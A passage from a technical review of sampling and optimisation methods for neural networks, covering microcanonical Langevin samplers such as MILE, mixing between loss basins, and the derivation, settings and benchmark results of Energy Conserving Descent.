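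In a simple version, the speed is always 1 and the energy function makes the size of the momentum equal to $e^{-U/(d-1)}$. The numerator is then $e^{-U}$, the target. Robnik and colleagues show that infinitely many other energy functions work. In one, the particle slows down where the target density is high, and in another it speeds up there, but the larger number of possible momenta makes up for the shorter time it spends in that region.

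In the constant-speed version, the gradient can only turn the particle. With $u$ for the direction of travel,

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=u,\qquad \frac{du}{dt}=-\frac{1}{d-1}\,(I-uu^{\top})\,\nabla U$$

The matrix $I-uu^{\top}$ removes the part of the gradient that points along the path, so the particle turns toward lower $U$ without changing speed.

The formula for the density assumes that the particle visits every state with energy $E$, but it may not do so without some randomness. *Microcanonical Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Helmholtz Theorem* (2026) gives the example of a round bowl in three dimensions, where a particle that starts by heading straight for the centre moves back and forth along one line forever. *Field-Level Inference with Microcanonical Langevin Monte Carlo* (2023) explains the general problem. A symmetry leads to a conserved quantity, as it does under gradient flow, so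 the particle can't reach states where that quantity has a different value.

Robnik and colleagues solve this with random "bounces", which change the momentum's direction but not its size. In their Langevin version, the direction changes slightly and randomly at every step. This noise needs no friction to balance it, and in the limit of small steps its strength doesn't affect the stationary distribution. On several standard test problems, these samplers consistently outperformed NUTS, a widely used, self-tuning form of HMC, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

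### Microcanonical ensembles of neural networks

Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues adapted the Langevin version to neural networks. Their method, MILE, first trains several networks in the ordinary way and then starts a chain from each one. Each chain runs for 50,000 steps of settling and automatic tuning, then another 10,000 to collect samples. Each step takes two gradient calculations, so a chain always needs 120,000, compared with about 1.1 million for NUTS in one comparison.

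The first tests of MILE used small networks with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. On a protein dataset, MILE added 19.5 minutes to the 12.4 minutes of ordinary training, while NUTS added 153 minutes. Their prediction errors were almost the same, 0.702 and 0.703, and the ordinary ensemble's error was 0.742. On one small dataset, MILE was slightly slower than NUTS.

MILE uses the full dataset at every step, which is impractical for large datasets. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) replaced the added noise with minibatch gradient noise. They proved that the sampler still has the right stationary distribution if this noise is equally strong in all directions, but not in general if it is uneven. In a ten-dimensional test, uneven noise raised a measure of squared bias from 0.003 to 0.245.

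To reduce the bias, the researchers estimate how noisy each parameter's gradient is and use the estimates to rescale the parameters. This lowered the bias in the test to 0.038. Rescaling can't remove all the bias because it ignores correlations between the noise in different parameters. The basic method also became unstable on a network with 428,000 parameters, so they added a rule that rejects steps with unusually large energy errors. The rule takes less computation than a Metropolis test but doesn't guarantee that the samples follow the right distribution.

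The table shows accuracy in per cent for ordinary ensembles and microcanonical ones. The two larger networks used minibatches.

| Network and data | Parameters | Ordinary ensemble | Microcanonical ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, clothing pictures | 61,706 | 91.8 | 92.5 |
| Attention network, film reviews | 106,190 | 78.6 | 78.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | 90.0 | 91.4 |
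| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | 76.9 | 77.3 |

An older minibatch method, SGLD with a step size that repeatedly rises and falls, also reached 91.4 per cent on ResNet-18, but only 76.4 per cent on the vision transformer. The minibatch sampler also improved on an ordinary ensemble of language models with 10.8 million parameters each. The samplers are useful for prediction, but a biased sampler can also predict well, so we can't conclude from these scores that the parameters follow the posterior.

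### Learning to produce samples

McGuinness, Fladmark and Vargas (2025), in *Path Integral Optimiser*, sample from $e^{-V/\sigma}$, where $V$ is the loss and $\sigma$ acts as temperature. They use a diffusion process related to those that generate images. Every run starts at the same point and takes a fixed number of noisy steps, and a second neural network learns to steer the steps so that the end points follow this distribution. This method avoids waiting for a long chain to mix, but it requires training the steering network first.

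The method worked fairly well on small problems. With 1,247 parameters, one version reached 81.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.2 per cent for Adam, though this was a single run and each step took a lot of computation. But with 15,900 parameters, on handwritten digits, its loss was 2.42, compared with 0.35 for Adam. If this is the usual cross-entropy loss, that is slightly worse than giving all ten digits equal probability, which would score 2.30. McGuinness and colleagues also lower $\sigma$ during training and keep only the best of several end points, so the networks they report wouldn't be samples from the original target distribution even if the steering were perfect.

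### Mixing within and between basins

For the other samplers, mixing is the main obstacle. De Luca, Nachman and colleagues, who work on Energy Conserving Descent, acknowledge in *Optimizers for Stabilizing Likelihood-free Inference* (2025) that they can't calculate the mixing time in advance for an arbitrary loss. They report that bounces shortened it in their experiments on language models.

Within one basin, the mixing time depends mostly on how much the curvature varies between directions. The steepest direction limits the step size, and the flattest direction determines how far the sampler has to travel. If the steepest curvature is a million times the flattest, Langevin updates need on the order of a million steps. HMC needs on the order of a thousand gradient calculations, because it keeps moving in the same direction instead of wandering.

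Moving between basins can take far longer, and the target limits how fast a sampler can do it. Suppose the ridge between two basins has a billionth of the target's probability. In the long run, a sampler with this target spends a billionth of its time on the ridge. If it moves in small steps, it must cross the ridge to change basins, so it can change basins only rarely. This applies to Langevin, Hamiltonian and microcanonical samplers. If the ridge is unlikely because it is high, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 would reduce its probability from about $10^{-9}$ to about $10^{-90}$.

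MILE avoids the problem by starting its chains from separately trained networks, which Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues say they rely on to find different basins. But then the optimiser determines how many chains end up in each basin. Suppose one basin has 99 per cent of the posterior probability and another has 1 per cent, but ordinary training reaches each half the time. If the chains never move between basins, half the samples will come from the basin that should supply 1 per cent.

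The HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues suggests that isolated basins may be less of a problem than this implies. For the same total computation, two or three chains did only slightly better than one. A single chain produced networks with quite different predictions, although it was very unlikely to have crossed high barriers. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the posterior has large connected regions that contain many different functions.

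To check mixing, they compared the variation within each chain with the variation across all chains combined, using a statistic called $\hat R$. It is close to 1 if the chains cover the same range, and larger if each chain is confined to its own region. For predictions, $\hat R$ was below 1.1 in about 91 per cent of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98 per cent on film reviews. For most individual weights $\hat R$ was also low, but for some it was very large, so the chains had not reached the same distribution over parameters.

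The chains don't need to agree fully in their parameters, since each would then have to visit every equivalent ordering of the neurons. But agreement in predictions on ordinary test data may be too weak a check, because networks that agree there can still differ on unfamiliar data. All the chains could also miss the same important region, and $\hat R$ would not reveal it.

### Does pretraining last long enough?

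Developers often pretrain a language model with about one pass through the data. The loss is usually still falling when training stops, and scaling laws predict that it would fall further with more text. The distribution over all the parameters is therefore still changing at the end of the run, since a stationary distribution would give a constant average loss.

Training may still reach a local equilibrium along some directions in parameter space. In steep directions, the starting position soon stops affecting SGD, but in very flat ones its effect would probably last longer than the 143,000 steps of a PolyPythias run. This is only a rough guide, because language models usually train with Adam and a changing learning rate.

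A comparison with the HMC study also suggests that pretraining is too short to sample from a chosen distribution. Each HMC chain took about 20 million gradient steps, roughly 140 times as many as a PolyPythias run, and still did not mix fully in its weights. Counting passes through the data would exaggerate the difference, because the study's 60 million passes over 40,960 images amount to about 2.5 trillion image calculations, and a large language model may train on trillions of tokens. The evidence is indirect because the networks and algorithms are very different.

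If training samples from a stationary distribution, the outcome should not depend on the early part of the run. Frankle and colleagues showed, in experiments with copied networks, that it does for image classifiers. Differences between seeds don't settle the question, because independent samples from a stationary distribution would also differ.

Fine-tuning depends on incomplete mixing. If it ran until the result no longer depended on the starting point, the model would lose everything from pretraining that the fine-tuning data and prior didn't supply. D'Amour and colleagues found that the pretraining seed still affected their BERT models after fine-tuning, so those runs had not mixed completely.

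## How does Energy Conserving Descent fix its distribution?

Energy Conserving Descent (ECD) is a family of optimisers that uses the same physics as the microcanonical samplers, but its target is a power of the loss instead of a posterior. With $F(\theta)$ for the loss and $d$ for the number of parameters, the density is

$$p(\theta)\propto\big(F(\theta)-F_0\big)^{-\eta d/2}$$

The user chooses two of these numbers in advance. The loss offset $F_0$ is a guess at the lowest loss training can reach, and the concentration exponent $\eta$ controls how strongly the density favours low loss. The formula is easy to write down because it depends on the network only through its loss and its number of parameters. But this also means that two networks with the same loss have the same density, however differently they behave.

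### A particle that grows heavier as the loss falls

Gradient descent with momentum is like a ball rolling downhill with friction, which drains the ball's energy until it comes to rest. Without friction, the ball would roll up the far side of every valley and keep moving. In a round bowl with 1,000 dimensions, a frictionless ball that evenly explored all the states its energy allows would typically have about half its energy as height above the bottom, so its loss would stay high.

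Silverstein and colleagues compare ECD to a snowball, which gains mass as it rolls down and can therefore slow down without losing energy. A particle with mass $m$ and speed $v$ has kinetic energy $\tfrac12mv^2$. In the simplest version of ECD the particle has no other energy, and its mass is

$$m(\theta)=\big(F(\theta)-F_0\big)^{-\eta}$$

The difference $F-F_0$ is the loss gap. If the energy stays at $E$, the speed must be

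$$v=\sqrt{2E}\,\big(F(\theta)-F_0\big)^{\eta/2}$$

With $\eta=2$, when the loss gap falls from 4 to 1, the particle becomes 16 times heavier and slows to a quarter of its speed.

The speed is zero only where the loss equals $F_0$, so the particle can't stop in a local minimum with a higher loss. De Luca and Silverstein (2022) proved this for the first version of ECD in *Born-Infeld (BI) for AI*. They took its equations from a relativistic theory in which the speed limit depends on position, and made the limit decrease as the loss decreases. At low loss, this version's density is the one above with $\eta=1$.

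They also found that ECD converges faster in shallow valleys. With strong friction, the distance to the minimum shrinks at a rate proportional to the curvature, whereas with ECD and an exact guess for $F_0$, the rate is proportional to its square root. If the curvature falls from 1 to 0.0001, friction-dominated descent becomes 10,000 times slower and ECD only 100 times slower.

### From energy to a density

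The momentum $\Pi$ is the mass times the velocity. The Hamiltonian is the formula for the energy in terms of position and momentum, which here is

$$H(\theta,\Pi)=\frac{\lVert\Pi\rVert^2}{2m(\theta)}=\tfrac12\big(F(\theta)-F_0\big)^{\eta}\,\lVert\Pi\rVert^2$$

Hamilton's equations turn this formula into a rule of motion:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial\Pi}=(F-F_0)^{\eta}\,\Pi,\qquad \frac{d\Pi}{dt}=-\frac{\partial H}{\partial\theta}=-\frac{\eta E}{F-F_0}\,\nabla F$$

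Under the second equation, the momentum changes in the downhill direction, so the path bends toward lower loss, much as light bends toward a material in which it travels more slowly.

A complete state consists of $d$ positions and $d$ momenta, so it is a point in a space of $2d$ dimensions, called phase space. The motion conserves energy, because

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial\theta}\cdot\frac{\partial H}{\partial\Pi}-\frac{\partial H}{\partial\Pi}\cdot\frac{\partial H}{\partial\theta}=0$$

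It also conserves phase-space volume, by Liouville's theorem. A small region of states may stretch into long threads, but any expansion in position comes with an equal contraction in momentum. If the particle's possible states start out spread evenly over all states of energy $E$, they stay that way.

If the motion is also chaotic enough to mix, a droplet that starts anywhere eventually spreads over the whole energy surface. The chance of finding the particle in a region is then that region's share of the phase-space volume.

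To get a density over parameters alone, we add up the possible momenta at each position. As with the microcanonical samplers, the energy fixes the momentum's size but not its direction, so the density is proportional to $\lVert\Pi\rVert^{d-1}$ divided by the speed. At energy $E$, the size of the momentum is proportional to $(F-F_0)^{-\eta/2}$ and the speed to $(F-F_0)^{\eta/2}$. This gives

$$p(\theta)\propto(F-F_0)^{-\eta(d-1)/2}\,(F-F_0)^{-\eta/2}=(F-F_0)^{-\eta d/2}$$

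The snowball's slowness accounts for only the second factor. With 1,000 parameters and $\eta=2$, halving the loss gap doubles the time the particle spends at each position, but multiplies the volume of possible momenta by $2^{999}$.

### The update rules

De Luca, Gatti and Silverstein (2023), in *Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning*, turn this motion into an algorithm. They use a logarithm of the Hamiltonian, $\log\lVert\Pi\rVert^2+\eta\log(F-F_0)$, which leaves the paths and the density unchanged but puts position and momentum in separate terms. With step size $\Delta t$, each update first changes the momentum:

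$$\Pi_{t+1}=\Pi_t-\eta\,\Delta t\,\frac{\nabla F(\theta_t)}{F(\theta_t)-F_0}$$

It then uses the new momentum to move the parameters:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{2\,\Delta t}{\lVert\Pi_{t+1}\rVert^2}\,\Pi_{t+1}$$

Gradient descent with momentum multiplies the old momentum by a constant $\beta$ below 1, subtracts the gradient, and moves the parameters by the learning rate times the result. Multiplying by $\beta$ acts as friction, removing part of the momentum at every step. ECD loses none to friction, and it uses the value of the loss as well as its gradient. Because $\lVert\Pi\rVert^2(F-F_0)^\eta$ is constant, ECD behaves like momentum descent with a learning rate proportional to $(F-F_0)^\eta$, which falls automatically as the loss falls. Both methods store two numbers per parameter, while Adam stores three.

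The logarithm also helps to preserve phase-space volume with finite steps. Each update first shifts the momenta by an amount that depends only on the positions, then shifts the positions by an amount that depends only on the new momenta. Each shift is like pushing a pack of cards sideways, which changes its shape but not its volume. The energy is only approximately constant, but on a fixed loss it oscillates around the right value for a long time, with errors of order $\Delta t^2$.

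By default, the algorithm replaces $\lVert\Pi\rVert^2$ with $\lVert\Pi\rVert^2+1$. The particle then can't climb above its starting loss unless the user gives it extra energy. This limit shrinks the region it has to explore, but also stops it from crossing higher barriers. The density follows the power law closely only where $(F-F_0)^\eta$ is well below its starting value.

### Random turns

A particle that conserves energy can keep moving forever without exploring. Sun and colleagues point out that in one dimension an ECD particle never turns around, because its momentum can't pass through zero. If it starts out moving uphill, it keeps climbing at increasing speed. In more dimensions its path can bend, but it may still enter a long-lived orbit.

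De Luca and Silverstein therefore added random bounces, like those in the microcanonical samplers. The 2023 algorithm makes a smaller turn after every step:

$$\Pi\leftarrow\lVert\Pi\rVert\,\frac{\hat\Pi+\nu z}{\lVert\hat\Pi+\nu z\rVert},\qquad \hat\Pi=\frac{\Pi}{\lVert\Pi\rVert}$$

where $z$ is a list of $d$ standard normal numbers. The energy stays the same because the momentum's size does. The turns favour no direction, so they also leave an even distribution over the energy surface unchanged.

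The angle of each turn depends on $\nu\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. With the default $\nu=10^{-5}$, the angle is about 0.6 degrees for a million parameters but 45 degrees for ten billion. With ten billion parameters, the path would resemble a random walk, so the user would have to reduce $\nu$.

### What η and F₀ control

The density is highest at the bottom of a basin, but most of the probability lies further out, where there is more room. Suppose the loss is $F_{\min}+a\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. The volume of a thin shell at distance $r$ from the minimum is proportional to $r^{d-1}$. Multiplying this by the density and finding the maximum gives the typical distance $r_*$:

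$$r_*^2=\frac{(F_{\min}-F_0)(d-1)}{a\,\big(1+d(\eta-1)\big)}$$

With 1,000 parameters and $a=F_{\min}-F_0=1$, the excess loss at this distance is 999 for $\eta=1$, about 1.0 for $\eta=2$ and about 0.1 for $\eta=11$. For $\eta=1$, the density falls only slightly faster than the volume grows, so the distribution hardly concentrates. A large network needs $\eta$ above 1 for its typical loss to be close to the minimum.

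For large $\eta$, ECD's density resembles the distributions in the previous sections. If the excess loss $x=F-F_{\min}$ is much smaller than $F_{\min}-F_0$, then

$$p(\theta)\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\eta d}{2(F_{\min}-F_0)}\,x\right)$$

approximately. This is a Boltzmann distribution with temperature $2(F_{\min}-F_0)/(\eta d)$. For $\eta=11$ in the example, the temperature is 1/5,500, the same as for a posterior with 5,500 training examples and a flat prior. Raising $\eta$ thus has about the same effect as adding copies of the training data to a posterior.

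However, a large $\eta$ can make the particle very slow. If the loss gap falls from 1 to 0.01 and $\eta=4$, the speed drops by a factor of 10,000. De Luca, Gatti and Silverstein suggest lowering $F_0$ to avoid this. Doubling $F_{\min}-F_0$ doubles the typical excess loss, but for $\eta=10$ and the same energy, it also makes the particle 32 times faster near the minimum.

The best value of $F_0$ depends on the lowest reachable loss, which the user may not know. Sun and colleagues describe what happens with each kind of guess:

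- **Exact.** The particle slows toward a stop as it approaches the minimum.
- **Too high.** It slows toward a stop where the loss equals $F_0$, before it reaches the minimum. In a finite step it may jump to a loss below $F_0$, and the algorithm can use such a jump as a signal to lower the guess. This also changes the target density during the run.
- **Too low.** Its mass stays finite, so it never stops. This is the case in which the particle can keep exploring and settle into a stationary distribution.

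### When the density adds up to one

The formula describes a probability distribution only if its total over all of parameter space is finite. In the quadratic bowl, if the guess for $F_0$ is too low, the total is finite for every $\eta$ above 1. For $\eta=1$ it is infinite, because far from the minimum every tenfold increase in distance adds the same amount. If the guess is exact, the region around the minimum alone makes the total infinite for every $\eta\ge1$.

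Sun and colleagues avoid the first problem by assuming the loss rises quickly enough. In one dimension with $\eta=1$, the density is $1/\sqrt{F-F_0}$, and they require its integral over the tails to be finite, which holds if the loss grows faster than quadratically.

Neural networks often violate this kind of condition because their loss can stay low arbitrarily far from the origin. The earlier network with output $uvx$ has zero loss along the whole curve $uv=1$. The low-loss strip around this curve gets narrower as $v$ grows, but only in proportion to $1/v$, so its total area is infinite. Even a large $\eta$ doesn't help, because the loss along the curve never rises.

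Adding a penalty $\tfrac12w\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss makes the total finite if $\eta$ is above 1 and $F_0$ is below the new minimum, because the penalised loss grows at least quadratically in every direction. The 2023 algorithm implements weight decay this way so that the motion still conserves energy. But it has no penalty by default, and adding one changes which solutions the density favours.

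### The constant-speed version

De Luca, Nachman and colleagues use a version called $q=1$. It is the constant-speed microcanonical sampler with $U=\tfrac{\eta d}{2}\ln(F-F_0)$. This choice makes $e^{-U}$ the same density as before, although the particle no longer slows down at low loss. With $u$ for the direction of travel, the motion is

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=u,\qquad \frac{du}{dt}=-\frac{\eta d}{2(d-1)(F-F_0)}\big(\nabla F-(u\cdot\nabla F)\,u\big)$$

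The gradient turns the particle more sharply where the loss gap is small, so the particle circles near the minimum.

The fixed speed makes the settings easier to choose. De Luca, Nachman and colleagues set $F_0$ to $F_{\min}-1$ by default, which keeps the turning rate from becoming extreme. For large $d$ and $\eta$, the typical distance from the minimum is then proportional to $1/\sqrt\eta$. Each step should be no longer than this distance, so they recommend a step size between $0.1/\sqrt\eta$ and $1/\sqrt\eta$.

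A larger $\eta$ shortens the steps, but the particle still has to travel from its starting weights to a region of low loss, which limits how large $\eta$ can usefully be. They estimate the largest useful $\eta$ as roughly the number of steps squared, divided by the number of inputs to each neuron. For 10,000 steps and 1,000 inputs, this is about 100,000. The estimate assumes a fairly direct path and a curvature of order 1, so it is only a guide.

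### Will the particle mix in time?

The derivation shows which distribution ECD would keep, but the user also needs the particle to reach it during training. De Luca and Silverstein illustrate the problem with a box that has a tiny hole leading to a much larger space. Most of the volume is outside, but a particle inside may take an extremely long time to escape. They think this picture is too pessimistic for ECD, because gradients pull the particle toward low loss and it moves quickly where the loss is high. They offer this as an intuition, without a general guarantee.

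Sun and colleagues proved that the average time to reach the global minimum does not grow exponentially with the height of the barrier, but only in one dimension and for $\eta=1$. They leave mixing times to later work. Extending the result to many dimensions may be difficult. Suppose that the loss gap on a ridge is twice the gap at the bottom of a basin and that their curvatures are similar. A rough volume calculation suggests that the chance of finding the particle near the ridge, compared with the basin, contains a factor of

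$$2^{-(\eta-1)d/2}$$

This factor is 1 when $\eta=1$, and about $10^{-150}$ when $\eta=2$ and there are 1,000 parameters. In the second case, the particle could still cross ridges on its way down, before it reached its stationary distribution, but once it had settled at low loss it would almost never change basins. So the concentration at low loss that makes ECD a good optimiser also makes it harder to sample several basins in their correct proportions.

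Symmetries can also prevent mixing, as they can in the microcanonical samplers. In an attention head, certain pairs of weight matrices can be rotated together without changing the output. Silverstein and colleagues showed that each independent rotation has a corresponding angular momentum, which is conserved when the motion is frictionless. The 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 has 580,608 such rotations.

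Random turns break these conservation laws, but they also let angular momentum build up. The particle starts with none, because it first moves along the gradient. As angular momentum grows, some of the particle's fixed energy goes into rotations that don't change the loss. Silverstein and colleagues therefore removed the symmetry by adding random, untrained biases inside each attention head.

### Minibatches change the target

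The derivation also assumes a fixed loss. With minibatches, the loss function changes whenever the batch does, and energy is no longer conserved automatically. ECD restores it by rescaling the momentum. In the basic version, the size becomes

$$\lVert\Pi\rVert=\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal E}{(F_{\text{batch}}-F_0)^\eta}}$$

where $\mathcal E$ is the starting value of $\lVert\Pi\rVert^2(F-F_0)^\eta$ and $F_{\text{batch}}$ is the loss on the current minibatch. This keeps the particle on the energy surface for that batch, but it doesn't preserve phase-space volume. De Luca and Silverstein acknowledge that rescaling slightly alters the distribution and expect the effect to be small.

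With minibatches, it could be large. For very small steps, the particle's speed is proportional to $(F_{\text{batch}}-F_0)^{\eta/2}$, and its rate of turning depends on the gradient of the same quantity. When batches change quickly, the particle responds to their average, so the density becomes

$$p(\theta)\propto\Big(\text{average of }(F_{\text{batch}}-F_0)^{\eta/2}\Big)^{-d}$$

For $\eta=2$ this is the intended density, because the average minibatch loss is the full loss. For other values it generally isn't. Suppose $\eta=4$ and two parameter settings both have a loss gap of 1 on the full dataset. At the first, every batch has a gap of 1. At the second, half the batches have a gap of 0.5 and half have 1.5. The average squared gap is 1 at the first and 1.25 at the second. With 1,000 parameters, the second setting is less likely by a factor of $1.25^{1000}$, or about $10^{97}$, although the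 intended density is the same at both.

This calculation leaves out the extra noise from finite step sizes. Sommer, Diao and colleagues found that uneven minibatch noise also biases the closely related microcanonical samplers. A single batch's loss can fall below $F_0$ even when the full loss never does, and the formula for the momentum then breaks down for most values of $\eta$.

### Equal loss does not mean equal odds

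Even if the particle mixes perfectly and every step uses the whole dataset, the formula does not directly give the probability of each solution. The density is the same at all points of equal loss, so the relative probability of two equally deep basins depends on their volumes.

Near the bottom of a basin, we can choose coordinates in which the loss is approximately

$$F(\theta)\approx F_A+\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}h_{A,i}\,\theta_i^2$$

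where $F_A$ is the lowest loss in basin $A$ and $h_{A,i}$ is its curvature in direction $i$. If we stretch each coordinate by $\sqrt{h_{A,i}}$, the basin becomes perfectly round. All basins with the same lowest loss then look identical, and they differ only in how much the stretching changed their volume. For two such basins, the odds are therefore

$$\frac{P_A}{P_B}\approx\prod_{i=1}^{d}\sqrt{\frac{h_{B,i}}{h_{A,i}}}$$

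De Luca and Silverstein derived this dependence on curvature for the first version of ECD. A basin that is narrower in many directions can be very unlikely even if each difference is small. With 1,000 parameters, a basin whose curvature is 2 per cent higher in every direction is $1.02^{500}$, or about 20,000, times less likely. With a million parameters, a difference of 0.002 per cent in every direction would have about the same effect.

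Neither $\eta$ nor $F_0$ appears in these odds, so the user can't change them with either setting. The settings matter only if the basins have different depths. For $\eta$ above 1, the odds then contain an extra factor of

$$\left(\frac{F_B-F_0}{F_A-F_0}\right)^{(\eta-1)d/2}$$

With 1,000 parameters and $\eta=2$, a loss gap that is 2 per cent larger makes a basin about 20,000 times less likely, the same factor as for the difference in curvature above. With $\eta=11$, it makes the basin about $10^{43}$ times less likely. A larger $\eta$ therefore gives depth more weight relative to volume, but the relative probability of equally deep basins still depends on their volume.

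To use these formulas, one must first find the basins and measure their curvatures very accurately. The quadratic approximation also fails in the flat directions that are common in neural networks. Scherlis and Belrose measured volume without that approximation, but their method is far too imprecise to compare two language models that training might produce.

A behaviour may also occupy many basins. For example, some of the small language models that learned to turn statements into questions used the correct grammatical rule, and others used a rule based on word order. ECD's density would be equal at two networks with the same loss, even if they followed different rules. The probability of getting the correct rule would depend on the total volume of the low-loss networks that follow it, relative to those that follow the other rule. One could estimate this probability without measuring volumes,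 by running ECD many times and counting how often each rule appeared. But the estimate would reflect ECD's stationary distribution only if the runs had mixed, and it would require training the networks first.

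## Do experiments bear out Energy Conserving Descent?

ECD's developers have tested it on toy functions, image classifiers, particle-physics data and a small language model. Eva Silverstein is an author of all four papers reporting these experiments. Most of the experiments measure how well ECD trains networks. Only one compares how often runs end in each basin with the odds the density formula predicts, and it uses a function of two parameters. As with the samplers, good benchmark scores are only weak evidence that the results follow the intended distribution.

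### Two basins of different widths

De Luca and Silverstein built a loss function with two round valleys, centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2):

$$F=1-e^{-0.4\,r_1^2}-(1-\epsilon)\,e^{-0.8\,r_2^2}+0.001\,r_1^2r_2^2$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the distances from the two centres. The number $\epsilon$, about one in a million, makes the valleys equally deep, and the last term makes the loss rise far from them.

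Since the depths are equal, the predicted odds depend only on the curvatures. At the first centre, the exponential contributes 0.8 and the last term contributes 0.064, so the curvature is 0.864 in both directions. At the second centre it is 1.664. Each direction contributes a factor of $\sqrt{1.664/0.864}$, so the odds are 1.93 to 1 in favour of the wider valley, and about 658 of 1,000 runs should end there.

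De Luca and Silverstein ran the first version of ECD, which corresponds to $\eta=1$, 1,000 times from the same starting point. The ratio of runs ending in the wider valley to runs ending in the narrower one came within about 11 per cent of the prediction, so between about 632 and 682 runs ended in the wider valley. The expected random variation is about 15 runs, so this result is consistent with the formula, but not with equal odds (500 runs) or with odds proportional to the valleys' widths instead of their areas (about 581 runs).

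The particle did not mix in this landscape without the random bounces. Each run stopped once the loss fell to about 0.001, so the experiment recorded which valley a particle reached first, not how it would have divided its time between the valleys if it had kept moving.

Mixing is also easy with two parameters and $\eta=1$. By the rough calculation in the previous section, a ridge between basins becomes extremely hard to cross when $\eta$ is above 1 and the network has many parameters. The experiment supports the formula in a case where the particle can move freely, but doesn't show whether it can do so in a large network.

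### A network with two known solutions

In the closest test with a neural network, De Luca and Silverstein trained a network to solve a partial differential equation, which relates an unknown function to its rates of change. The network represented the unknown function, and the loss measured how badly that function violated the equation and the boundary conditions. The problem had two known solutions, and ECD found both with good accuracy across hundreds of runs. The bounces could lead it to different solutions from the same starting weights.

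Then, every 1,000 steps, they changed the points at which they checked the equation, which has an effect similar to minibatches. Of 12 runs, 11 reached one solution and the remaining run reached the other. With so few runs, the true frequency of the rarer solution could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to nearly 40 per cent.

They did not calculate how often ECD should find each solution, though they wrote that doing so would be interesting. The calculation would require the total volume of the low-loss weights that represent each solution, which is much harder to obtain than two curvatures. None of the later papers compares predicted and observed frequencies for an image classifier or a language model either.

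### Getting past barriers

De Luca and Silverstein also tested ECD on the Ackley function, a bumpy surface with many local minima around one global minimum. They started from 100 random points and gave ECD five attempts from each. ECD came very close to the global minimum from 90 of the points, while gradient descent with momentum did so from only two. They had to give the particle extra energy, because otherwise it moved back and forth in the first valley forever.

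The comparison put momentum at some disadvantage. The researchers chose its settings by the lowest loss it reached in 200 steps, which led to a large step size. With steps that large, it could jump out of valleys but not settle at the bottom of one. Gradually shortening the steps might have helped.

Sun and colleagues' theorem on the time ECD takes to reach the global minimum gives a reason to expect an advantage. For $\eta=1$, the particle's speed is proportional to the square root of the loss gap, so it moves fastest at the top of a ridge. Suppose that two valleys lie one unit either side of a ridge. The loss gap is 1 at the bottom of each valley and rises in a straight line to $1+h$ at the top. If the speed equals the square root of the gap, the crossing time is

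$$2\int_0^1\frac{dx}{\sqrt{1+hx}}=\frac{4\big(\sqrt{1+h}-1\big)}{h}$$

This is 1.33 for a ridge of height 3 and 1 for a ridge of height 8. Under the exponential law for SGD, at a temperature of 1, the same increase in height would make the wait about 148 times longer. Random reversals can send the ECD particle back before it crosses, but a higher ridge does not make this more likely if the reversals come at a steady rate.

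The theorem assumes that the loss offset $F_0$ is below the minimum and that motion is continuous, whereas the actual algorithm takes finite steps. It also covers only one dimension, which is a more serious limit. In one dimension, a particle that keeps going in the right direction must cross the ridge, but with many parameters it also has to find a way over among an enormous number of directions.

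### Image, graph and language benchmarks

In 2022 experiments, ECD and SGD with momentum performed about equally well on two standard image tasks. On handwritten digits, ECD averaged 99.18 per cent accuracy and SGD 99.17. On CIFAR-10, ECD scored 92.43 per cent and SGD 92.63.

In 2023, De Luca, Gatti and Silverstein made a broader comparison that included Adam and AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. The table shows mean scores, where higher is better. Most are accuracies in per cent, but the protein task and some language tasks use other measures.

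| Task | ECD | SGD | Adam | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 82.57 | 82.50 | 79.01 | 78.71 |
| Tiny ImageNet (images) | 66.44 | 64.83 | 61.67 | 59.84 |
| ImageNet (fine-tuning only) | 70.49 | 70.49 | 70.48 | 70.48 |
| Subjects of research papers (graph) | 71.55 | 71.81 | 72.37 | 72.41 |
| Functions of proteins (graph) | 74.67 | 65.79 | 77.42 | 77.44 |
| GLUE (eight language tasks, fine-tuning BERT) | 83.26 | 83.19 | 83.43 | 83.54 |
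| **Average** | **74.83** | **73.10** | **74.06** | **73.74** |

ECD had the highest average, but it was clearly best only on Tiny ImageNet. It came last at predicting the subjects of research papers, and both versions of Adam beat it on the protein task and on the language average. Its advantage over Adam comes from the image tasks. A developer who used SGD for images and AdamW for everything else would have averaged 75.20, so the results show that ECD is fairly reliable across different tasks, but not that it is better than a well-chosen alternative.

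Each mean comes from only two to ten runs, and some of SGD's averages don't match the individual results in the paper's appendix. On CoLA, a language task that involves judging whether sentences are grammatical, the results table gives SGD 60.54, but the three runs listed in the appendix average 57.29. If the listed runs are right, ECD compares better with SGD on language tasks than it does in the table.

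The learning rate also affects the comparison. On the image tasks, all the optimisers used a constant learning rate and then averaged the weights from the later part of the run. SGD usually performs best with a schedule that lowers the learning rate. On the language tasks, SGD and Adam had such a schedule, and ECD came close to them without one.

One experiment does bear on the density formula. De Luca, Gatti and Silverstein trained an image classifier with 56 million parameters and raised the exponent $\eta$, which controls how strongly the density concentrates at low loss, from 1 to 4. The training loss fell with each increase, as they had predicted, but test accuracy improved only up to $\eta=2.5$. After weight averaging, test accuracy was highest at $\eta=1$, where training loss was also highest.

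The lower loss is only a rough confirmation of the formula. A larger $\eta$ also makes the gradient change the momentum more at each step, which could speed up training even if the particle never reached its stationary distribution. A stricter test is possible. In a round basin with many parameters, the formula implies a typical excess loss of about

$$\frac{F_{\min}-F_0}{\eta-1}$$

Raising $\eta$ from 2 to 4 should therefore reduce the excess loss to a third, and doubling $F_{\min}-F_0$ should double the excess loss. The researchers did not compare their measurements with these predictions, and they kept $F_0$ at zero in all the benchmarks.

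### Accuracy and spread in particle physics

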